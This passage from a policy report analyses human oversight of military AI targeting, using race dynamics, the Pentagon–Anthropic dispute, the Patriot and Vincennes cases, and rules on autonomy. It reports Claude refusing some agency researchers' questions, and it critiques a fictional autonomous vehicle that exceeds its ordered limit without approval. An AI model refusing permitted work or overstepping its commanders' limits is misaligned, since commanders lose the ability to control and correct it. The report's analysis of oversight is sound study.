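The survey of 9,000 people also suggests that the amount of training may matter. If reliance on AI rises before it falls as people learn more about it, a half-day introduction might make a wary sergeant overconfident. This is speculative, because the survey compared different people at one time rather than following individuals as they learned. A trial could test the idea by randomly assigning staff to a short course, a long course or none, and later checking how they handle right and wrong advice from the system they actually use.

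Training may work better if it covers the particular system as well as AI in general. A general course could have taught Central Command's staff that AI makes mistakes, but they also needed to know that Maven did not check how old its records were.

### When the procedure does the trusting

Kahn and colleagues point out that the same errors can occur without any individual bias if standard operating procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with decisions at the top of the organisation. In a footnote, they similarly attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted rather than to officers having only seconds to decide.

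Suppose a headquarters orders its reviewers to treat any score above 90 as confirmed unless they have written evidence against it. The potato store scores 91. A reviewer who trusts the software confirms it. Another thinks the trucks look wrong for a military depot, but she has no written evidence, so she confirms it too. In an experiment like the one at West Point, she might well have rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this problem with teams in a laboratory, because testing her alone would not reveal it.

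## Does competition weaken oversight?

Someone in authority has to write a rule like the one that treats any score above 90 as confirmed. One reason they might is fear of falling behind. States compete in war and in preparing for it, commands and services within a military compete for money and attention, and companies compete to sell their models to it. Each kind of rivalry could reduce the time people spend checking AI systems, but each affects different people.

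Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, argue that racing pressures developers and users to deploy systems before testing them adequately, which makes other risks worse. In Annett's military version of this argument, acting at the tempo of AI brings more advantage than waiting for countries to agree on norms.

### The race argument as a game

Suppose two rival militaries each decide how long to review their AI systems' proposals. If both review at length, each scores 3. If both review briefly, each scores 2, because each faces a faster enemy without gaining an advantage. If only one reviews briefly, it strikes first and scores 4, while the slower side scores 1.

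| Blue's score, then Red's | Red reviews at length | Red reviews briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Blue reviews at length | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Blue reviews briefly | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Red reviews at length, Blue gets 4 by reviewing briefly and 3 by reviewing at length. If Red reviews briefly, Blue gets 2 by reviewing briefly and 1 by reviewing at length. Blue therefore does better with a brief review whatever Red does, and the same is true for Red. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

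So far, the scores have left out the harm a side's own mistakes do to it. Subtracting a penalty, c, from the score of any side that reviews briefly accounts for this harm, which includes missiles wasted on potato stores, real depots left standing, friendly troops hit by mistake and allies who withdraw their support. A brief review now scores 4 − c against a careful enemy and 2 − c against a hasty one. Once c exceeds 1, a long review is better whatever the other side does, so neither side needs a treaty to make it careful. If c is 1.5, for example, a brief review gives Blue 2.5 instead of 3 against a careful enemy, and 0.5 instead of 1 against a hasty one.

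These numbers are only illustrative. The dispute is about how large c is and whether commanders perceive it. In an earlier example, a cell that doubled its list without adding staff let 50 mistakes through instead of ten. If the harm from each of the 40 additional mistakes is 0.02 on the game's scale, c is 0.8 and haste is still the better choice, but at 0.03 each, c is 1.2 and it no longer is. A modest disagreement about the harm from one bad strike can therefore reverse the conclusion.

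Commanders may also misjudge c. If it is 1.5 but both sides believe it is 0.5, both will review briefly and end up with 0.5 each instead of 3. They can easily underestimate it because they see the time saved the same day, while a mistake may take months to emerge, if it ever does. And c includes only the harm that a side suffers or chooses to count. The people of Minab suffered most of the harm from the strike on the school. A commander who gives no weight to foreign civilians will have a smaller c than one who does, even if they make the same errors.

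The result also depends on how bad it is to be the slower side. Suppose a careful side facing a hasty enemy scores 0.5 instead of 1, and c is 1.2. Blue's better choice then depends on what it expects Red to do. A long review is better if Red is careful (3 against 2.8), but a brief one is better if Red is hasty (0.8 against 0.5).

### What Washington has asked for

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gives no estimate of either risk. In the game's terms, this amounts to saying that c is less than 1.

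The strategy directs the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements", meaning Pentagon rules that are not required by law. It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. Hegseth said that such barriers were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University, the Air Force's education centre.

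None of this requires an officer to spend less time on a target. A commander could receive a new model within 30 days and still require 12 minutes for every nomination. Some of the barriers probably should have been removed, and even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the Pentagon for not building its ability to evaluate AI, say their removal was long overdue. But a reviewer can use those 12 minutes well only if someone has learned where the model tends to fail. Thirty days is not long to learn how a model handles harvest traffic, especially if the harvest is six months away.

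The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires both speed and assurance. It calls for the most advanced models to be available to national security staff "without delay" and to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also requires testing and evaluation. Its definition of controllability, which covers monitoring a system and taking corrective action, is close to what this report means by control. It does not specify whether speed or assurance takes priority if a model is ready to deploy before testing is finished.

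Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither identifies an office responsible for assurance nor directs funding for it. Besides ordering a revision of the directive on autonomous weapons, however, the memorandum gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation. People must still apply these methods to each model, and the memorandum leaves that work to the national security agencies in general.

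Fast delivery is also easier to enforce than user understanding. An official can check whether a model arrived within 30 days, but no document sets a comparable date or number for how well its users should understand it. Staff who are short of time will probably put the deadline first, because their superiors can measure whether they met it.

### Are China and Russia in the same race?

The memorandum asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It gives no evidence for this, but it orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying how other countries use and govern AI. The public text of the January strategy refers to a race and to adversaries, but does not name China or Russia. It also says the United States is ahead, which could be a reason to take more time.

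The Chinese procurement requests and Russian projects described earlier support the idea of a race to acquire AI. They don't show how long a Chinese or Russian officer spends reviewing a target, or whether either military has shortened its reviews in response to American actions. A race to cut oversight is therefore a hypothesis about all three countries, and documents from only one of them support the part about motive.

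A mistaken belief in such a race could still cause harm. In the version of the game where being slow is especially damaging, Blue reviews briefly if it thinks Red does, even if Red is reviewing carefully. Red may then notice that Blue has sped up and do the same.

Arms control is one way to change the incentives to compete. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describe what verification required under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet, because no method of inspecting a model gives results that experts would generally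 accept.

Verifying the length of a review would be harder still, because satellite images that show how many launchers a country has can't show whether an officer read a file for 12 minutes or for one. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control. They also discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency instead of agreed limits. Rivals could, for example, describe their review procedures to each other. Doing so would help most where each side would be careful if it expected the other to be careful too. If c is really below 1, each side would have a reason to describe a careful procedure but follow a hasty one.

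### Rivalry between commands

American military commands have reasons to hurry even if no foreign rival is gaining on them. The January strategy told every military department, combatant command and defence agency to name at least three AI projects within 30 days. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must then "track and rank" these projects "by speed and impact" and report on them every month. Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office will review the resources of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI.

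Suppose two commands receive the depot-finding program on the same day. One starts using it immediately. The other spends a month comparing its results with what local analysts know, and discovers the problem with the farm cooperatives. At the end of the month, the first command has hundreds of users and the second has almost none. Ranking commands by how quickly they adopt the program would reward the first, even though it has learned less about the software.

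A measure of "mission impact" could correct this if it included wrong nominations and the share of them that staff caught. Under the strategy, the office that does the ranking also chooses the measures. If that office counts targets processed, the command that switched the program on immediately will look better on both measures.

Some of the pressure to use AI comes from lower down. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who refuses to see staff about a piece of work unless they have "run it through AI at least once". The official partly wanted staff to learn a new skill through practice, but the rule doesn't require them to check the software they use.

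Competition between commands is much easier to change than rivalry between states, because the commands have a common superior. The Secretary could rank the commands by how many planted mistakes their reviewers catch, without a treaty or inspectors.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Competition between suppliers could weaken oversight if the military can replace a company that restricts the use of its models with one that doesn't. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the main test of this so far.

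Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for use in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The January strategy called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

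The conflict reached a crisis over the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to a senior official cited in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an Anthropic executive had contacted someone at Palantir to ask whether the raid had used Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Hegseth about the danger of depending on one company. Fortune reports that he described it as a "whoa moment" for the leadership.

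On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. On 3 March, he formally found that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose frontier models it allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, as Kane and Chaudhry recount.

Removing Claude took longer than the order allowed. According to the Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone, Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools, and Palantir had to replace those too, although Scientific American quoted a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models". The Pentagon announced on 5 October, a little over seven months after the order, that it had stopped using Claude. Some analysts had thought this could take 18 months.

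Accounts of the final months differ. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites several people who said the military was still using Claude in the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. The accounts can both be true only if these people meant uses outside Maven, which is possible because Michael said the whole transition was only about 90 per cent complete.

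The courts have split because the Pentagon relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation under a law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

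### A supplier's leverage over oversight

For a while, Anthropic had leverage to refuse contract terms, mostly because it was the Pentagon's only supplier. Once seven other companies were on the list, a refusal caused the Pentagon much less difficulty.

Even at its strongest, this leverage did little to improve the quality of human review. Neither of Anthropic's limits prohibited the reported use of Claude to rank targets in Iran, because an officer still approved the strikes. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not require that officer to understand the file or have 12 minutes to read it. If the official's account of the Maduro raid is right, Anthropic had to ask another contractor how the military was using its model, so it was poorly placed to supervise a headquarters' use of it.

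The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court still found the Pentagon's concern reasonable.

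Under the ruling, a supplier's attempt to restrict how the military uses its model can itself count as a supply chain risk, even without hostile intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. If the ruling stands, other companies will know that imposing such restrictions can lose them more than one contract. Memorandum 11 also limits suppliers' control by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval.

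Keeping the off switch inside the chain of command may improve control, if somebody there can use it. The rule against unapproved changes should also help comprehension, since users cannot learn how a model behaves if it changes without notice. But an outside check disappears. Its legitimacy is debatable, because nobody elected Anthropic to decide what American forces may do, yet neither document replaces it with another outside check.

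Suppliers still set some limits despite competition. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, the last of these goes further than the two limits Anthropic defended. Its practical effect depends largely on whether a ranked target list counts as an automated decision when an officer approves it after 20 seconds.

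Having several suppliers also has advantages for oversight. The Pentagon can drop an unreliable model, and a headquarters could give the same file to two models and look closely at where they disagree. Michael's own argument was that any single supplier might fall behind. He said Maven's users liked one replacement, ChatGPT, better than Anthropic's model and found another, xAI's Grok, "way faster than both of them", but he did not say which made fewer mistakes.

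More suppliers also mean more testing. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 models a year to evaluate. If each evaluation took 30 days, testers would be evaluating two or three models at any time. The Pentagon has cut staff in the offices that do this work. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not expanded its evaluation workforce, infrastructure or legal capacity to match the longer list of suppliers.

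### Reasons for care, and the cost of delay

Militaries have reasons of their own to avoid unreliable systems. Kane and Chaudhry point out that operators learn not to trust a model if nobody has mapped its failures, and that they bypass systems they don't trust. A command that skips this testing may therefore lose the speed it hoped to gain. That loss raises c, and commanders can see it.

Competition works best at correcting failures that users notice. The Pentagon reacted strongly to the possibility that Claude would refuse an order, and users see a refusal immediately. If the model labels a potato store as a military depot, the error can look like a success, which gives nobody a reason to stop using the model. Commanders may therefore judge the harm from refusals and crashes fairly accurately but underestimate the harm from errors that look like successes.

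Adoption is often much slower than the strategy requires. The Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. Slow adoption limits how many decisions a bad model can affect, but delay caused by poor networks doesn't help anyone understand the software better. Slow adoption elsewhere also offers little reassurance about targeting, because Maven's user numbers roughly doubled during 2026.

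Delay can also do direct harm, because rockets may continue to land on a headquarters' troops or on a nearby town while it waits for a better-tested program. If a long review does harm d to the careful side in this way, apart from any advantage it gives the enemy, being careful is the better choice only when c, the harm from an error, exceeds 1 + d. If d is 0.5, c must exceed 1.5, so a value of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

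Delaying an update can also prolong old mistakes. The record for the school in Minab was wrong for years before anyone loaded it into Maven, and Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies. A two-week trial on a command's own target files would be easier to justify than a year of testing, during which the command would have to work without the function.

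## How much of the risk comes from autonomy?

Hasty testing and short reviews would cause harm even if a person approved every shot, but much of the public argument about military AI concerns weapons that can fire without approval. Such weapons are not new. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists several that can select and attack targets under defined conditions, including the Army's Patriot missile system, the Navy's Aegis combat system and drones like the Harpy. Patriot and Aegis crews have both killed people by mistake, and the official inquiries that followed are some of the best evidence on how much of the danger comes from autonomy and how much from the people and rules around it.

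### Five separate choices

When a military gives a weapon autonomy, it chooses separately which task to automate, whether the system waits for approval, how long and how widely it acts unattended, whether anyone can recall it, and whether its behaviour changes in use. People often talk about autonomy as a single quantity that a weapon has more or less of, which obscures these separate choices.

CSET's 2024 study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the nearly identical settings of Patriot and Aegis. A "track" is an object the radar is following.

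| Setting | Who identifies the track | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | The operator | The operator |
| Automatic identification | The system | The operator |
| Semi-automatic engagement | The system, which also picks out the threats | The operator |
| Automatic engagement | The system | The system, unless an operator stops it |

When identification is automated, the operator still decides whether to fire but may know less about the track. Identifying a track by hand requires looking at its speed, position and radio signals. An operator who is given the label "hostile" has less work and a few more seconds, but may not look at any of these. Onnasch and colleagues found that automation helps with routine work but makes failures harder to recover from, which suggests the same trade-off.

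In automatic mode, a system no longer waits for approval before engaging a target, as it does in semi-automatic mode. The operator has less work because they don't have to act on every target, but they can stop a mistake only if they notice it before the missile launches. When a system does wait for approval, the time people have to decide depends on the target. An officer could leave the warehouse unapproved for a week, while a Patriot crew facing a missile may have seconds. Commanders can also switch between the two modes without changing the machine. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

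The longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers, the more can happen that the person who launched it did not expect. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for five hours covers 50 times the area of a gun that guards two square kilometres for ten minutes, and operates for 30 times as long. Multiplying area by time, a crude measure, gives the drone 1,500 times as many chances to encounter something unexpected. The officer who launched it has nothing to do during the flight, and their information about the area gets older every minute. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends to attack a tank formation 20 minutes after spotting it. The tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval lets the swarm hunt for them one by one.

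Recalling a weapon requires a working link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their connection. Russia's V2U drone is autonomous, according to Ukrainian intelligence, and can reportedly find and attack targets without radio control. Once the link fails, nobody can intervene, even if the weapon has another 20 minutes of fuel. While the link works, somebody has to watch closely enough to know when to intervene, which adds to their workload. Decision-support software has a similar problem if nobody can withdraw a target nomination once it has moved to another list.

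When a system's behaviour changes, the harm is mostly to its users' understanding of it. CSET describes how Boeing added software to the 737 Max to help prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained it to them well. Two of the aircraft crashed within six months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots had the authority to intervene, but first they had to work out what the aircraft was doing. An AI model that learns during operations, or that a supplier replaces every few months, can put officers in a similar position, and they have to learn the system again each time it changes.

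### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles. The other two targets were friendly aircraft. The system had classified one, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radars, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. Three crew members died. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory retrospective, Hawley (2007) puts the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 per cent.

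That sounds like a badly broken machine. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. The share of bad engagements was high because there were only nine real missiles, or one for every 4,000 or so friendly flights. If the same system had guarded an area with 100 friendly flights, it would have made such a mistake in about one campaign out of 200, with exactly the same degree of autonomy. (The estimate is crude, since some flights probably passed several batteries and others none.)

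The board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy was poorly suited to these conditions. Its protocol was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. A battery could also have almost no access to what other units knew.

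The Army had chosen many of these conditions. CSET cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default. Hawley writes that tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information was never included in the operators' training. Investigators criticised that training for relying on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

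The default setting does not explain all of the incidents, because Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of them. In those cases, according to CSET, a person confirmed the attack on a track that the system had misidentified. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented these incidents.

Afterwards, the board called for more operator control. Until then, two soldiers in a van had run engagements. The Army tried replacing them with a larger command post, similar to the one on Aegis cruisers, and tested it along with new software after training that ran until the summer of 2006. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The crews had more control over engagement decisions, but they could not yet make them well and had completed their training events without reaching the required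 standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. Hawley partly agrees because he thinks a flawed original concept can be impossible to correct. But the Army could change Patriot's default mode, training and staffing without buying a new missile.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The Navy used Aegis differently. CSET describes training and doctrine that favoured sailors' decisions over the system's. Several people helped identify a track, and they could do it by hand even when the system was in an autonomous mode. However, one of CSET's main sources is a 1991 training manual, which may reflect lessons from the Vincennes disaster three years earlier rather than what the ship's crew had learned before it.

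On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The captain had less than five minutes to decide what to do. He ordered the ship to fire, and all 290 people on board the plane died. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had performed as designed and had collected accurate data.

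Those data showed the airliner climbing, but a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three others on watch believed the same, although it is not clear that they reached this conclusion independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, which left little time to check it against the data.

A person's wrong report replaced correct information from the crew's own system. In this sense the crew rejected that information, though "misread" may be the better word. Nothing in Crowe's review suggests that anyone saw the correct altitude and disbelieved it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* also reported that the crew misinterpreted the data on altitude, speed and bearing.

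CSET goes further, stating that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues repeat this in their West Point paper, but they cite the CSET study, which Kahn co-wrote, so the two are not independent. Crowe contradicts them in his review, writing that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and that identification was a matter for human judgment.

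The wrong identification came partly from a task that the designers had left to people. An operator checked the aircraft's radio signals and found a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was not sending that code. The equipment's range setting did not follow an aircraft automatically, so an operator who left it on the airfield could pick up a different plane there. Crowe thought this might have happened. Automating the range adjustment might have prevented the error.

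Crowe doubted that either mistake decided the outcome. The crew had initially labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", so the captain had to treat it as a threat until someone proved otherwise. The aircraft was also flying towards the ship and not answering warnings. Crowe may be right, but he was not neutral, because he had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

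Crowe suggested that the ship's large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

The two services therefore operated very similar systems in opposite ways. Patriot crews accepted a wrong label from the system, while the Vincennes crew replaced correct data with a wrong report. A different mode might not have helped on the Vincennes, since an Aegis set to fire automatically on approaching hostile tracks could also have shot down Flight 655. These events were 15 years apart and involved different threats, so they cannot show how often either approach leads to disaster.

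Civil aviation provides far more experience. Airbus software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing traditionally gives pilots the final say. CSET finds that both approaches have worked well when the manufacturer applied them consistently in design, training and operations.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow would probably have expected accidents under both the Army's and the Navy's arrangements. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to interrupt. The Patriot incidents fit this description, because the Defense Science Board found a complex chain of failures and, according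 to Hawley, there were less than ten seconds to break it in the Tornado case.

Perrow also saw a conflict between the remedies. Tight coupling requires immediate responses practiced in drills, which Patriot crews had plenty of, while complexity requires people to stop and think.

From the late 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run complex and dangerous technology for years with remarkably few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied aircraft carriers, among others. Their crews train constantly, take small failures seriously and, in an emergency, defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on a flight deck can stop a landing if something looks wrong. CSET recommends looking for ways to apply such principles to AI.

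A rule like the flight deck's would have let the analyst who recognised the farm cooperative's trucks stop the strike. But a carrier crew sees within seconds whether a landing went well and gets thousands of chances to improve, while a targeting staff may never learn that it bombed a potato store. Perrow's pessimism therefore seems more justified for targeting than for flight decks, at least where headquarters do not check their results. His theory is hard to refute, though, because a long safe record can always mean that the accident has not happened yet.

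### A ship's gun and a list of 1,000 targets

Suppose a captain switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes, set to shoot down anything that comes within two kilometres of the ship at more than twice the speed of sound. No friendly aircraft is due to fly that fast nearby. The gun fires without further approval, but the captain has made one decision, understands what it covers and can switch the gun off.

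In a headquarters on shore, officers approve every one of 1,000 nominations a day. They don't know why the software ranked the targets as it did, and they have a few minutes for each. The targets could be anywhere in the country. Although a person approves each strike, these officers probably have less control than the captain.

The captain's advantage depends on the limits holding. If a friendly jet unexpectedly crosses the area at that speed, the gun will fire at it before anyone can react. With 41,000 friendly sorties, the sky over Iraq in 2003 was a bad place to rely on such limits. The officers on shore would have much more control with 20 nominations a day and access to images that the software had not selected. The comparison depends mainly on how many decisions people must make, how well they can predict the results and how long they have to reverse them.

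### Two accounts of where control is lost

Many people see weapons that select and attack targets by themselves as a distinct danger. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", according to NDTV. Part of the objection is the moral view that a person should decide whether another person dies.

Human approval also has practical benefits. Even a tired approver sometimes notices something the software cannot detect. If 1,000 drones run the same program, they could all make the same mistake within minutes, whereas some of 1,000 soldiers would hesitate or refuse. Having to approve each target also limits how fast a force can attack.

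Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object in *Meaningful Human Command* that this concern rests mainly on theory, since it would be hard to point to a fully autonomous weapon in successful use. The V2U may be a counterexample if the reports about it are accurate.

On the other account, people lose control earlier, though they still formally approve each strike. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how several of the dangers discussed earlier could combine. An officer sees only what the software has ranked, and questions the software less as it keeps performing well. Staff then judge the strike using the same data systems that recommended it, and responsibility spreads among designers, commanders and operators. This loss of control is harder to detect than an autonomous weapon, because every strike still has an approval on file.

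Annett and Giordano refer to "measurable cognitive effects" but give no measurements, so their essay is more useful as an explanation than as evidence. In the semi-automatic Patriot engagements, people did approve a system's mistake. Minab is a less certain example because it is unclear how much Maven contributed.

Some arithmetic connects the two accounts. Removing approval adds a number of mistakes equal to the errors that reach the approvers multiplied by the share they would have caught. If 50 wrong nominations reach approvers who catch 80 per cent of them, removing the approvers adds 40 mistaken strikes. If the approvers have only seconds for each file and catch 4 per cent, removing them adds two.

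Autonomy at the approval step therefore adds the most risk where human review is good, because where integration has already made review a formality, most of the harm exists even with a human approver. This is a better argument for repairing review than for abolishing it, since removing approval could also increase the number of strikes. This calculation does not address the moral objection to autonomy.

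### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Drawing on earlier reviews, they list four elements that definitions of meaningful human control share: trained users with clear information, the means and enough time to intervene, a predictable and well-tested system, and accountability throughout the system's life.

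They think this standard suits war badly. Close supervision depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up much of the speed that militaries want from autonomy. Western armies already handle a similar problem with people through mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to do it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. The idea has some merit, because setting limits in advance is a real form of control, and the captain with the automatic gun relied on it.

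A fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues exposes a weakness. An unmanned vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander has ordered it to send a notification and a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour once it is under way. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold, but present this as the initiative expected of a human subordinate.

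For an ambulance, this seems right, and a human driver would probably have done the same. But the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could check it, and the approval came too late to control the decision. Suppose the vehicle were armed and had orders to stay in one valley. An enemy could jam its radio and create the conditions in which it may reinterpret those orders. Designers could require it to stop or turn back when it loses contact, at least where a limit protects other people, but that would reduce the independence that the proposal is meant to allow.

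Mission command also assumes that subordinates understand what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that researchers have not measured or even defined machine understanding. Yet they revise an earlier assessment of whether shared understanding can apply to machines from "yes and no" to "yes", taking shared understanding to mean functional confidence. Their main support is the story of the vehicle, but they invented that story, including the machine's understanding of its orders.

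### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The revised American doctrine for joint targeting also points towards giving machines more initiative, describing future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". According to NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg report, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But other passages warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine does not provide. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tools they use.

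"Initiates actions" means that the system does not wait for approval, but doesn't specify which task it performs. An AI that redirects a drone's camera while an officer watches is a much smaller step than one that launches a missile. The published excerpts also don't specify how long the system may act, whether the officer can recall it, or how many actions one officer must monitor. If it starts 60 actions an hour and an officer needs two minutes to understand each, half will go ahead without the officer understanding them.

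A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. The Pentagon gave its assurance about a human in the loop and added that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". On the same day it announced a network of AI agents, which Stanley said would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. These replies do not make clear whether software that ranks 1,000 sites overnight has selected any of them.

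## What do current rules require of human control?

Whether software has "selected" a target matters legally, because most rules written for military autonomy apply only to weapons that select and attack targets themselves. The older law of armed conflict applies to every attack, including one that an officer approves based on a software recommendation.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

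The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises. Distinction forbids attacking the warehouse if it holds only potatoes. Proportionality can forbid attacking even a real depot if the staff expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

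The rules on precautions govern how people prepare and carry out an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, still applies to American forces, and the US government accepts that this law includes distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions.

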